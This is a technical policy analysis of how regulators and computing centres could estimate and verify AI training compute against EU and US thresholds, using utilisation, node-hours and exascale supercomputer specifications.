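Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a developer's two estimates and treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. This tolerance is too generous for a run near a threshold. A laboratory that used 2 × 10^25 operations could declare 3 × 10^24 from the model's design without exceeding it.

For a sharper test, the inspector can calculate the utilisation that a declared total implies. The inspector divides the total by the chip-seconds in the centre's log and by the peak rate. For Apertus, this gives 6.74 × 10^24 / 2.14 × 10^25, or 32%, well within the usual range. If the developers had declared 2 × 10^24 for the same hours, the implied utilisation would be 9%, and they would have to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time. A low figure does not prove cheating, since inefficient software has the same effect.

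The regulator could also make its own estimate from energy use. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and provide this documentation on request. However, providers of openly licensed models that do not pose systemic risk are exempt under certain conditions. For a model like Apertus, a regulator may have to rely on what the developers chose to publish.

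Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures with one another cannot expose a fraud in which all the figures are false but consistent. To detect that, the regulator needs access to the hardware or help from a third party that has it, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips. They note that a third party's evidence is weaker when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. Science centres can have the same problem. Staff of the Swiss centre helped write the Apertus report, so the centre's logs are not independent evidence in that case.

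### Finding undeclared runs

A science centre can rule out most of its projects from node-hours alone. Even at peak 16-bit speed, reaching the upper EU threshold of 10^25 operations takes 2.8 million GH200-hours, or about 700,000 node-hours on Alps. A project that used fewer node-hours there cannot have passed the threshold unless it trained in FP8, which would halve the limit. The 1.5 million node-hours for Apertus exceed that limit, so an inspector would then look at utilisation.

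For commercial clouds, Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules, which would require companies to identify anyone with access to large amounts of computing, and a register of large clusters, compiled with satellite images and energy data if necessary. They estimate that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' cooperation for either measure. Public science centres already do much of what the customer rules would require, since researchers usually have to describe what they want the machine time for. The Apertus team, for instance, used the Alps supercomputer under a numbered grant from the centre that runs it.

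They also suggest inferring training compute from a model's test results, since models trained with more operations tend to score higher. This needs no cooperation from the developer, but it is imprecise. In trials on a model with 3 billion parameters, the Apertus team changed the design and training method and matched a conventional model's training loss with 30% to 40% fewer tokens. An inspector who assumed the conventional design would overestimate the compute by 40% to 70%, more than the Commission's margin allows. Inspectors could therefore use test results to detect a model trained with ten times the declared compute, but not one slightly over a threshold.

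Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting employees who report violations, which EU law already does to some extent. Chips that securely log their computations would give stronger evidence, but the technology is not ready. Until it is, a developer could avoid notice by splitting a run among several centres and staying below the node-hour limit at each. The centres would discover this only by comparing records.

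## How much of the peak a training run obtains

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run obtains on the operations its model requires. It is the only term in the hardware-based estimate that a centre has to measure or estimate rather than look up. On the exascale machines with published tests, utilisation in 16-bit training ranged from about 17% to 37%. Two runs that use the same chips for the same number of hours can therefore differ in training compute by a factor of more than two.

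### Required and executed operations

Suppose a chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. A monitoring tool may show that it is busy 95% of the time, while its hardware counters show 400 trillion operations per second, or 40% of the peak. If a quarter of those operations repeated earlier work to save memory, the model required only 300 trillion per second, so the utilisation is 30%. A centre that used 95% instead of 30% in the hardware formula would more than triple the calculated total.

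The repeated work usually comes from recomputing activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass. The backward pass uses them to calculate corrections to the parameters, but in a large model they can take up more memory than the chips have. Developers therefore keep a few, discard the rest, and rerun parts of the forward pass when the backward pass needs the missing ones. This technique is called activation checkpointing and is unrelated to the checkpoints that save a model in case of a crash.

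If developers repeat the whole forward pass, the chips execute 8PD operations for a model that requires 6PD, so the required operations are three-quarters of what the counters record. If developers repeat only some layers, the chips execute between 6PD and 8PD operations.

The European Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, which can determine whether a model reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If the counters record 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the run repeated every forward pass, only 9 × 10^24 count toward the threshold. The exemption suits a threshold meant to track capability, because recomputation reproduces earlier results without adding to what the model learns.

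Published speeds often include recomputation without making this clear. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) tested their training software, AxoNN, on three supercomputers. They report 36.3% of peak for a model with 80 billion parameters on 8,192 of Frontier's graphics dies, and project that this many dies would train the model on 2 trillion tokens in 25.5 days. That schedule requires 28% of peak at 6PD, or 37% at 8PD, which counts recomputation and is close to the reported figure. They used activation checkpointing, so their percentages almost certainly include the repeated work, and multiplying them by three-quarters gives a better estimate of utilisation.

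The same correction probably applies to an earlier Frontier study by Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*. They also used activation checkpointing and report the operations the hardware executed, which they say closely match the operations of the model. With full recomputation the two counts should differ by a third, so their count for the model probably includes the recomputed operations too.

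### Memory bandwidth

Frontier's MI250X chips peak at 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read up to 3.2 trillion bytes per second, so they need to perform about 120 operations for each byte they read to reach the peak. Multiplying large matrices takes well over 120 operations per byte. Rescaling a layer's output takes only a few, so the chip runs at a few percent of its peak during that step.

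Dash and colleagues measured an average of more than 180 operations per byte on Frontier and concluded that memory was not the limit. They put the break-even point at about one operation per byte, but the chip's specifications imply about 120. Their conclusion still holds for the average, although the margin is a factor of 1.5 rather than 180, and individual steps can fall well below the average. Memory traffic was evidently slowing them down somewhat, because they gained up to 30% in speed from FlashAttention, which calculates attention in small blocks to avoid writing large tables to main memory.

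### Communication between nodes

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results, and the links between nodes are much slower than those within a node. On Frontier, the two dies on one card can send each other 200 gigabytes per second, but dies on different nodes can send each other only 25. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) describes the machine's network bandwidth as limited compared with that of AI-oriented machines.

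Developers try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a node. If they split each layer's matrices among several dies, the dies must combine their results after every layer. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend splitting layers across no more than the eight dies of one node. The way software distributes the model can affect training speed more than the chips do. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) reports speeds per die up to 2.4 times those of ZeRO-3, a standard method that spreads the parameters over all the chips and collects them whenever a layer needs them. Those tests used at most 384 dies.

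Communication takes up more of the time as a job grows. Singh and colleagues enlarged their model along with the number of dies, so that each die always had about the same amount of work:

| Graphics dies on Frontier | Model parameters | Total speed (exaFLOP/s) | Reported share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 5 billion | 0.04 | 41.1% |
| 8,192 | 80 billion | 0.57 | 36.3% |
| 16,384 | 160 billion | 1.02 | 32.4% |
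| 32,768 | 320 billion | 1.38 | 22.0% |

The last doubling, from 16,384 to 32,768 dies, raised the total speed by only 35%. Two separate jobs on 16,384 dies each would have performed almost one and a half times as many operations in the same time as the single large job. The largest test used less than half of Frontier's 75,264 dies, so it is not evidence of what a run on the whole machine would obtain.

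Faster chips can obtain a smaller share of their peak, because they finish their calculations sooner and then wait for the same network. Singh and colleagues also ran a 40-billion-parameter model on two other machines, using 4,096 chips of each. Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, and Alps has GH200s. Each node on both machines has four chips and four network connections of the same speed. The Alps chips have 3.2 times the peak speed of Perlmutter's but ran 1.8 times as fast in the tests. The reported share of peak was 48.5% on Perlmutter and 27.0% on Alps. The team used different model code on the two machines, so the network is probably not the whole explanation.

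A training run would probably also obtain a smaller share of the FP8 peak than of the 16-bit peak, because FP8 doubles the peak on many chips without making the network any faster.

### Idle time in a pipeline

A very large model does not fit on one node, so developers often divide its layers among groups of nodes that work like an assembly line. They split each batch of data into small pieces and send them through one after another. The last group is idle until the first piece arrives, and the first group is idle at the end while the others finish. With p groups and m pieces, the idle time is roughly (p − 1)/m of the working time.

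For a model with a trillion parameters, Dash and colleagues used 64 stages and 1,600 pieces, so the idle time was only about 4% of the working time. With 64 pieces, the chips would have been idle for nearly as long as they worked.

Weather models trained on Aurora show how much idle time can lower utilisation. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) reports 38.4% of peak for a model with 40 billion parameters, which had 20 stages and 140 pieces, and 24% for a model with 80 billion parameters, which had 26 stages and only 52 pieces. By the formula, idle time rose from 14% of the working time to 48%. That increase alone would have lowered utilisation to about 30%, so it accounts for more than half of the fall.

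Developers can cut the idle time by using more pieces, but that usually means a larger batch, and models may learn less well from very large batches. Dash and colleagues expected this to be a major obstacle to using a large part of Frontier. The largest batch they knew of for training an openly released language model was 16 million tokens, about the size Apertus later used.

If the batch cannot grow, adding nodes leaves each with less work. On Aurora, Hatanpää and colleagues kept the batch at 140 samples and quadrupled the nodes from 720 to 2,880, but the speed rose by a factor of only 2.4. This limit particularly affects exascale machines because they have so many chips to supply with work.

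### Software for AMD and Intel chips

Most large-scale training software was written for Nvidia chips, but Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's. To run a standard package on Frontier, Dash and colleagues had to translate code from Nvidia's programming language, prepare components in advance because the usual automatic method failed, and ask AMD's developers for versions of some libraries.

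Singh and colleagues found that one kind of matrix multiplication in their 320-billion-parameter model ran at 6% of peak on Frontier, while others reached 55%. The slow kind read its matrices in an order that AMD's library handled badly. The team's software now times several orders at the start of a run and uses the fastest, which cut the calculation time per batch from 30 seconds to 13.

In tests, even multiplying two large matrices, with no network involved, reached only 65% of the peak on a Frontier die, compared with 90% on an A100. The chip can apparently do better, since Frontier's HPL-MxP score of 11.4 exaFLOP/s is about 79% of the machine's 16-bit peak. The 65% figure therefore probably reflects the software of the time. If so, utilisation on Frontier could improve without hardware changes.

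The Aurora run obtained the highest share of peak among the exascale tests, even though Aurora's chips are less common. Hatanpää and colleagues themselves wrote much of the software that divides the work, and designed it for the machine. Aurora's network connections attach to the conventional processors rather than the graphics chips, as Goto and colleagues explain, so the weather team used the processors for communication while the graphics chips kept calculating. When the weather team tried the same approach on other systems, programs hung or ran poorly. A laboratory without specialists who can write such software would probably obtain a lower share of peak.

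### Failures and restarts

When a node fails, a large job loses the work done since its last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. If a job crashes every four hours, saves a checkpoint every 24 minutes and takes 30 minutes to restart, each crash loses 12 minutes of work on average plus the 30-minute restart. That is 42 minutes out of every 240, or about 18%.

Erben and colleagues cite a much smaller loss for Meta's Llama 3, an estimated 1% of utilisation. The model was trained on 16,384 H100s, with a chip failure about every three hours, so this would mean losing only two to five minutes per failure, depending on whether the 1% is a share of the run's speed or a percentage point of utilisation. Meta may have recovered that quickly, or the estimate may leave out part of the restart time. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on all of JUPITER would fail about every two hours.

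Losses appear to be larger on a science machine, judging by the Apertus developers' figures. Their main run used 6 million chip-hours, about two-thirds of the 8.8 million they would allow for a repeat with interruptions. Utilisation was 33% while the chips were training, but would be about 21% over the whole 90 days of a repeat.

Short tests leave these losses out. Singh and colleagues ran ten training steps and averaged the last eight. Hatanpää and colleagues project that training their 40-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours on 10,080 nodes, too short a run for many failures to occur. Training a language model with about 10^25 operations would take weeks on the same machine.

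### Measured speeds

The table makes the published results as comparable as possible. The last column multiplies the Singh and Dash figures by three-quarters to exclude full recomputation.

| Model | Machine and size of job | Kind of run | Reported speed or share of peak | Estimated utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Alps, 4,096 chips | Full training run | 723 tokens per second per chip | 33% while training, 21% with interruptions |
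| Hatanpää and colleagues, 40 billion | Aurora, 10,080 nodes | Scaling test | 38.4% | 37% |
| Hatanpää and colleagues, 26 billion | LUMI, 1,008 nodes | Scaling test | 34.8% | 35% |
| ORBIT-2, up to 10 billion | Frontier, 32,768 GPUs | Scaling test | 1.8 exaFLOP/s | 22–29% |
| Singh and colleagues, 5 billion | Frontier, 512 dies | Ten-step test | 41.1% | 31% |
| Singh and colleagues, 320 billion | Frontier, 32,768 dies | Ten-step test | 22.0% | 17% |
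| Singh and colleagues, 60 billion | Alps, 6,144 chips | Ten-step test | 23.4% | 18% |
| Singh and colleagues, 40 billion | Perlmutter, 4,096 chips | Ten-step test | 48.5% | 36% |
| Dash and colleagues, 22 billion | Frontier | Short test | 38.4% | 29% |
| Dash and colleagues, 175 billion | Frontier | Short test | 36.1% | 27% |
| Dash and colleagues, 1 trillion | Frontier | Ten-step test | 32.0% | 24% |

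Apertus is the only full training run in the table. It obtained 33% of the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues' short test, on the same machine and the same number of chips, would come to about 20% after the correction for recomputation. A later team can therefore sometimes obtain more of the peak than a short test did.

Aurora's figure of 38.4% needs correcting for a different reason. Hatanpää and colleagues give each graphics chip a 16-bit peak of 458 trillion FLOP/s, but their percentages imply a peak of about 440 trillion. With the stated peak, 38.4% becomes 37%. Using a higher peak lowers the percentage because the measured speed stays at 10.21 exaFLOP/s. The paper's "peak performance" of 11.21 exaFLOP/s is also a measured speed, but it leaves out the time spent combining updates from different copies of the model, so 10.21 exaFLOP/s is the right figure for estimating training compute.

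The result may also overstate the share of its peak that Aurora would reach when training a language model. The weather model divides its map into windows and compares points only within each window, so different nodes can process different windows with little communication. A language model normally compares each token with all earlier tokens in its input.

ORBIT-2, which turns coarse climate data into detailed maps, has a similar advantage because it cuts each map into tiles that separate GPUs can process. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports sustained speeds of up to 1.8 exaFLOP/s on 32,768 GPUs. If the paper counts each graphics die as a GPU, as most work on Frontier does, that is about 29% of the 16-bit peak, or 22% if the operation count includes full recomputation. If it counts each whole card as a GPU, both percentages halve.

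Most of these estimates fall in the lower half of the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give for language models, and the largest tests on Frontier and Alps fall below it. Singh and colleagues list better results for commercial systems, with 55% for MegaScale on 12,288 A100s and about 45% for Google on more than 50,000 of its own chips. Large jobs can therefore run efficiently with a suitable network and mature software, but a science centre cannot assume that its machine will do as well. The European Commission's example value of 50% is higher than any estimate in the table.

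### Values for an exascale machine

The time calculation needs utilisation over the whole period in which a job holds its nodes, including crashes and restarts. Reasonable values, as shares of the dense 16-bit peak of those nodes, are:

| Value | Utilisation | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 15% | The largest Frontier language-model test, at 17%, less a tenth for interruptions |
| Middle | 25% | Between Apertus's 21% with interruptions and 33% without |
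| High | 40% | Slightly above Aurora's 37%, with better software and very few interruptions |

The middle value also fits the smaller Frontier tests. Tests of language models on up to 8,192 dies obtained between 24% and 31% of the peak without recomputation, or about 22% to 28% if interruptions take up a tenth of the time.

No exascale run in the table obtained 40% of peak, even in a short test. That high value is still useful because a regulator who wants to know how soon a machine could reach a threshold needs the fastest plausible speed. Software also tends to improve during a machine's life. A value of 60% would require a science machine to obtain a larger share of its peak than the commercial systems that Singh and colleagues list.

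A poor match between model and machine can reduce utilisation below the low value. Singh and colleagues project that training a 640-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 15 months on 8,192 Frontier dies, which implies utilisation of about 12%. A team would probably improve its software or choose a smaller model before committing to such a run.

These results apply better to some machines than to others. JUPITER has the same chips as Alps, where Apertus was trained, so the share of peak that Apertus obtained is a good guide for JUPITER, although JUPITER is more than twice as large. El Capitan's chips are newer than Frontier's but come from the same manufacturer, so the Frontier results are a rougher guide. LineShine has no accelerators, and none of these runs used a comparable machine, so its HPL-MxP score of 7.92 exaFLOP/s is a safer starting point than a percentage measured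 on GPUs.

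## How long an exascale machine needs to reach 10^25 or 10^26

A developer using a whole exascale machine, training in 16-bit arithmetic, would probably reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in ten days to a month. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take between three and a half and eleven months. But many projects share these machines, and a project with a tenth of a machine would need years to reach 10^26.

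### The formula

time = threshold ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × share of the machine × share of time available)

The peak rate is the whole machine's dense peak in the number format used for training. Utilisation covers everything that happens while the job holds its nodes, including crashes and restarts. The share of time available covers the periods when the job holds no nodes because it is waiting in the queue or the machine is down for maintenance. Each period of lost time should count in only one of these two terms.

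Frontier has 37,632 graphics cards with a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion FLOP/s each, or 14.4 exaFLOP/s in total. At 25% utilisation, it would perform 10^25 operations in 32 days. If the job had only 20% of the nodes and could run for 80% of the time, it would take 201 days.

The same calculation for the other machines needs their peak rates:

| Machine | Chips | BF16 peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | BF16 peak of the machine (exaFLOP/s) |
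| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 981 | 44.1 |
| Aurora | 63,744 | 458 | 29.2 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 989 | 23.3 |
| Frontier | 37,632 | 383 | 14.4 |

El Capitan's chip count comes from its core count, as JUPITER's did. The June list from TOP500 (2026) gives El Capitan 11,340,000 cores. Each MI300A chip counts as 252 cores (24 processor cores and 228 graphics compute units), so the machine has exactly 45,000 chips. AMD rates each chip at 981 trillion FLOP/s in dense BF16.

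LineShine isn't in the table because it has no accelerators, so its estimates start from its HPL-MxP score. On the other four machines, 25% of the BF16 peak is between a third and three-quarters of the HPL-MxP score. The estimates below assume LineShine would train at half its HPL-MxP score, with a range from a third to all of it.

### Days to each threshold

The table assumes that one job has the whole machine all the time. The last two columns give results for 25% utilisation, with the range for 40% down to 15% in brackets.

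| Machine | HPL: 10^25 | HPL: 10^26 | HPL-MxP: 10^25 | HPL-MxP: 10^26 | BF16 peak × utilisation: 10^25 | BF16 peak × utilisation: 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | 53 | 527 | 15 | 146 | 29 (15–44), from HPL-MxP | 292 (146–438), from HPL-MxP |
| El Capitan | 64 | 640 | 7 | 69 | 10 (7–17) | 105 (66–175) |
| Frontier | 86 | 855 | 10 | 102 | 32 (20–54) | 321 (201–535) |
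| Aurora | 114 | 1,144 | 10 | 99 | 16 (10–26) | 159 (99–264) |
| JUPITER | 116 | 1,157 | 15 | 146 | 20 (12–33) | 199 (124–331) |

The last two columns are the appropriate estimates for a training run. The HPL times assume FP64 arithmetic and are about twice the middle estimates on LineShine and about seven times on Aurora. A regulator who relied on HPL would expect JUPITER to take almost four months to reach 10^25, when it could plausibly do so in less than two weeks.

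The HPL ranking also differs from the order of estimated training speed. LineShine ranks first on HPL, but El Capitan would probably train a model almost three times as fast. Frontier ranks above Aurora and JUPITER on HPL, but by the middle estimates it is the slowest of the five at training, because its older chips gain less from 16-bit arithmetic.

The HPL-MxP times are much closer, except for Frontier. Frontier's benchmark run reached 79% of its 16-bit peak, about twice the share on El Capitan, Aurora or JUPITER. No published training run on Frontier has come close to that share, so ten days is too optimistic for Frontier, even with much better software.

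The middle estimate of 32 days for Frontier may also be optimistic. The largest language-model test reached only about 17% of the peak, so a run on the whole machine would probably take closer to 54 days.

A centre planning a run should start from the middle of the range. A regulator who wants the earliest date a machine could pass a threshold should use 40% utilisation and also account for FP8. The chips in El Capitan and JUPITER can run FP8 at twice their BF16 peak, and EU rules count each FP8 operation in full. At 25% utilisation, which is probably optimistic for FP8, El Capitan would reach 10^25 in about five days. Frontier's and Aurora's chips have no FP8 circuits, so the BF16 times still apply to them.

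### A tenth or a fifth of a machine

If utilisation stays the same, a job with a fifth of the nodes takes five times as long:

| Machine | 10^25 with 20% of the machine | 10^25 with 10% | 10^26 with 20% | 10^26 with 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Capitan | 52 days | 105 days | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Aurora | 79 days | 159 days | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| JUPITER | 99 days | 199 days | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
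| LineShine | 146 days | 292 days | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| Frontier | 161 days | 321 days | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |

A training run that started on Frontier on 1 January 2027 and used the whole machine would pass 10^25, the EU threshold, on 2 February. With 20% of the nodes it would pass on 10 June, and with 10% on 18 November. It would reach 10^26 in May 2031 with 20% of the nodes and in October 2035 with 10%, by which time Oak Ridge will probably have retired the machine.

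Smaller jobs finish a little sooner than the table suggests, because their chips spend less time waiting for the network. In Singh and colleagues' tests on Frontier, after the correction for recomputation, a job would take 271 days to reach 10^25 on 8,192 dies and 112 days on 32,768. Using four times as many dies shortens the run by less than 60%, rather than the 75% the formula gives with fixed utilisation.

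Centres also limit how long one job may run, so a long training run can lose time waiting in the queue between jobs. Under a 48-hour limit like the one on Alps, a 20-day run on JUPITER would need ten jobs. If each job waited a day in the queue, the run would take about a month.

### What 10^25 costs in node-hours

A research project doesn't usually receive a percentage of a machine. It receives a number of node-hours, and 10^25 operations cost very different numbers of them on different machines:

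| | Frontier | Aurora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 peak of one node | 1.53 petaFLOP/s | 2.75 petaFLOP/s |
| Node-hours for 10^25 at 15% utilisation | 12.1 million | 6.7 million |
| At 25% | 7.3 million | 4.0 million |
| At 40% | 4.5 million | 2.5 million |
| At 100% | 1.8 million | 1.0 million |

As with Alps, the last row shows which projects were too small to reach a threshold. A 16-bit run that used fewer than 1.8 million node-hours on Frontier cannot have reached 10^25 operations.

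The US Department of Energy distributes much of the time on both machines through INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers from universities, companies and laboratories. For 2027, INCITE will have up to 60% of the centres' allocable time and expects to make awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. Teams requesting more must justify it in detail. A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, receives another 10% to 30%, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

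At 25% utilisation, 2 million node-hours would yield 2.8 × 10^24 operations on Frontier or 4.9 × 10^24 on Aurora. To reach 10^25 with that award, a team would need 91% utilisation on Frontier, which is not realistic, or 51% on Aurora, well above anything published for the machine. But INCITE proposals can cover up to three years. A team that received 2 million node-hours in each of three years and spent them all on one model would reach 10^25 with 30% utilisation on Frontier or 17% on Aurora.

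Most of the large awards go to simulation. INCITE (2026) lists 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier to simulate how drugs affect a protein that moves citrate into cells, and 2 million node-hours on Aurora plus 1 million on Frontier for a quark physics project. Neither project's description mentions training a large model.

The award closest to the EU threshold is 3 million Aurora node-hours in 2026 for AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to build language models for science. At 25% utilisation, those hours would yield 7.4 × 10^24 operations, and at 34% they would reach the threshold of 10^25. Hatanpää and colleagues obtained about 37% on Aurora with a weather model, so the award is in theory enough to train one model past the threshold.

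The project is unlikely to spend the whole award on training one model. It plans models ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, and the award also has to cover evaluation and later stages such as reinforcement learning. If half of the node-hours went to smaller models and tests, the largest model would need 67% utilisation to reach 10^25. A dense model with 400 billion parameters passes that threshold at about 4.2 trillion training tokens, while the full award at 25% utilisation would be enough for 3.1 trillion. However, the 2026 award is a renewal, and any earlier node-hours that went into the same model would also count.

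Another 2026 project, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has 700,000 Frontier node-hours to build a language model with 100 billion parameters from the health records of American veterans. Even at peak speed, that is less than 4 × 10^24 operations, so the award is too small to reach 10^25. At 25% utilisation, the total would be about 9.7 × 10^23, almost ten times the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Reaching that threshold at the same utilisation takes only about 73,000 node-hours on Frontier. Any award of the size INCITE expects to make would pass it if the team spent the time training a single model.

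At 25% utilisation, training a single model to 10^26 operations would take the department 73 million node-hours on Frontier, or 88% of the machine's node-hours in a year. On Aurora, it would take 40 million, or 43%.

### Lux and its successors

Newer machines change these figures because each node performs far more operations per hour. The first to open is Lux. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs it, lists more than 500 nodes of MI355X chips. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) divides the machine's FP64 peak by AMD's FP64 figure for one chip and gets about 4,030 chips, or 504 nodes. It finds that the FP8 and FP4 peaks are consistent with the same number.

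That count also settles whether Lux's FP8 peak of 20 exaFLOP/s assumes sparsity. It comes to 5 petaFLOP/s per chip, which is AMD's dense FP8 rating for the MI355X. The rating with sparsity is about twice as high. Lux's dense BF16 peak is therefore about 10 exaFLOP/s, and the formula gives:

| Lux | Utilisation | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16, whole machine | 15% | 77 | 772 |
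| BF16, whole machine | 25% | 46 | 463 |
| BF16, whole machine | 40% | 29 | 289 |
| FP8, whole machine | 25% | 23 | 231 |

Lux has a sixth of Frontier's HPL score but would take only about one and a half times as long to reach 10^25 operations in BF16, and less time in FP8.

These times hold only if Lux runs without stopping. Oak Ridge plans on 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 79% of what 504 nodes could supply, which raises the middle BF16 figure from 46 days to 58. About half of the node-hours go to the Genesis Mission. If one Genesis project received all of that half, the same computation would take about four months.

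The change is larger in node-hours. At 25% utilisation, 10^25 operations in BF16 take about 560,000 node-hours on Lux, compared with 7.3 million on Frontier. A centre that relies on rules of thumb developed for an older machine will therefore miss large runs on a new one.

The other half of Lux's time is available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA, and TechRadar describes it as for sale. OLCF asks partners to commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, which it says would allow jobs on 400 nodes for eighteen days. On ordinary assumptions of 25% utilisation in BF16, that minimum yields about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold. In FP8 at 40% utilisation, which would require excellent software, it yields 10^25 and reaches the threshold.

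Oak Ridge's next large machine, Discovery, will use AMD's MI430X chips. Delivery is due in 2028, and according to Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL*, researchers should start work on it in 2029. Its chip count isn't public, so the formula can't be applied to it yet.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received a small trial system for its Doudna supercomputer, with 144 Nvidia Blackwell chips, in January 2026. It planned to deploy the full machine late in the year, using Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) advertises a Vera Rubin rack with up to 144 graphics chips as having more than 7 exaflops of "AI for science" and 5 petaflops of FP64. The first number is 1,400 times the second. The rack's FP64 peak would be less than twice the score of the slowest machine on the TOP500, which Tom's Hardware puts at 2.857 petaflops, so the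 list will become an even poorer guide to training speed as these systems arrive.

### Argonne's plans, and Europe's

Argonne has announced two much larger AI machines, Equinox and Solstice. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* lists 10,000 Blackwell chips for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice. Equinox was due in 2026, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* specifies the first half of the year. There is no public confirmation that it is running. The November announcement from TOP500 (2026) reports no change in the top ten since June.

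Solstice has no announced date, and its financing may not be settled. In July, Argonne asked companies and universities for help with a centre of 100,000 graphics chips, with Nvidia as an anchor partner. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. Smith doesn't mention Solstice, but the planned centre matches it in size and partner.

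The two machines have a combined advertised speed of 2,200 "AI exaflops", or 20 petaFLOP/s per chip. ITPro doesn't give the number format, but the figure fits a Blackwell chip's 4-bit peak with sparsity. Halving it once to remove sparsity and twice more to go from 4 bits to 16 leaves 2.5 petaFLOP/s per chip. Solstice would then have a dense BF16 peak of 250 exaFLOP/s, and at 25% utilisation it would reach 10^25 in under two days and 10^26 in under three weeks. Equinox would take ten times as long, about the same as JUPITER. Solstice would be the first of these government machines on which a project with a 20% share could pass 10^26 within a few months.

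In Europe, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich expects its Vera Rubin machine, Blue Lion, in 2027. Nvidia says it will have about 30 times the computing power of the centre's present system, but that figure is too vague to convert into training operations. France is to get Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale machine, and EuroHPC has chosen the French company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for a machine called LUMI-AI, according to ITPro. Estimates for all three machines will have to wait until their chip counts are known.

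### Compared with industrial sites

Commercial AI sites reach the same totals in hours or days. Epoch AI, cited by ITPro, estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene have a combined BF16 peak of about 2,100 exaFLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, the two sites together would perform 10^25 operations in under four hours and 10^26 in 38 hours. El Capitan, the fastest of the science machines for training, would need 75 days for 10^26 at the same utilisation.

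The 38-hour figure measures capacity and doesn't describe a likely training run. The two sites belong to different companies, which also use their chips to serve customers. Published tests used far fewer than a million chips, and utilisation tends to fall as jobs grow. At 25% utilisation, the run would take 53 hours. A run on 100,000 H100s, which is easier to compare with published results, would take 33 days to reach 10^26 at 35% utilisation.

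Despite those doubts, the difference in scale is very large. The two sites have about 145 times Frontier's BF16 peak. A company with a tenth of their combined capacity could pass 10^26 in under a month, while the Department of Energy would have to dedicate Frontier to the run for most of a year.

### Lower caps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The limits on using a shared science machine would do little to prevent a run of that size. At the middle estimates, El Capitan would pass 10^24 in 25 hours, Aurora in a day and a half, JUPITER in two days, and LineShine and Frontier in about three. If JUPITER had the same 48-hour limit as Alps, one job on the whole machine could exceed the cap. A project using a tenth of Frontier would reach it in 32 days.

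A cap of 10^23 would leave only hours. El Capitan would pass it in two and a half, and Frontier in just under eight.

Some existing awards are also large enough to break such a cap. If the veterans' health project spent all 700,000 of its Frontier node-hours on one model, it would reach 10^24 operations at 26% utilisation and fall just short at 25%. Published utilisation for language models on Frontier ranges from 17% to 31%, so the size of the award alone doesn't determine whether the model would exceed the cap.

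## Training split across sites or stages

A project that cannot get enough time on one supercomputer can train its model on several, or start from a model that someone else has already trained. In either case, the node-hours at one centre account for only part of the model's training compute. Whether a rule covers such a model depends on whether the threshold applies to the model's total training operations or to the speed of a single machine.

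### Thresholds for models and for clusters

The EU, California and New York thresholds apply to a model, so they include its training operations wherever they took place. A cluster threshold applies to the speed of a single installation. The now-defunct cyber provision of Executive Order 14110 combined both kinds of threshold by covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 101,000 H100s. El Capitan, the fastest exascale machine in BF16, has a peak of less than half that speed.

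Suppose three laboratories train one model together for 50 days, using all of El Capitan, Aurora and JUPITER at 25% utilisation:

| Machine | BF16 peak (FLOP/s) | Operations in 50 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| El Capitan | 0.44 × 10^20 | 4.76 × 10^25 |
| Aurora | 0.29 × 10^20 | 3.15 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER | 0.23 × 10^20 | 2.52 × 10^25 |
| Total | 0.97 × 10^20 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

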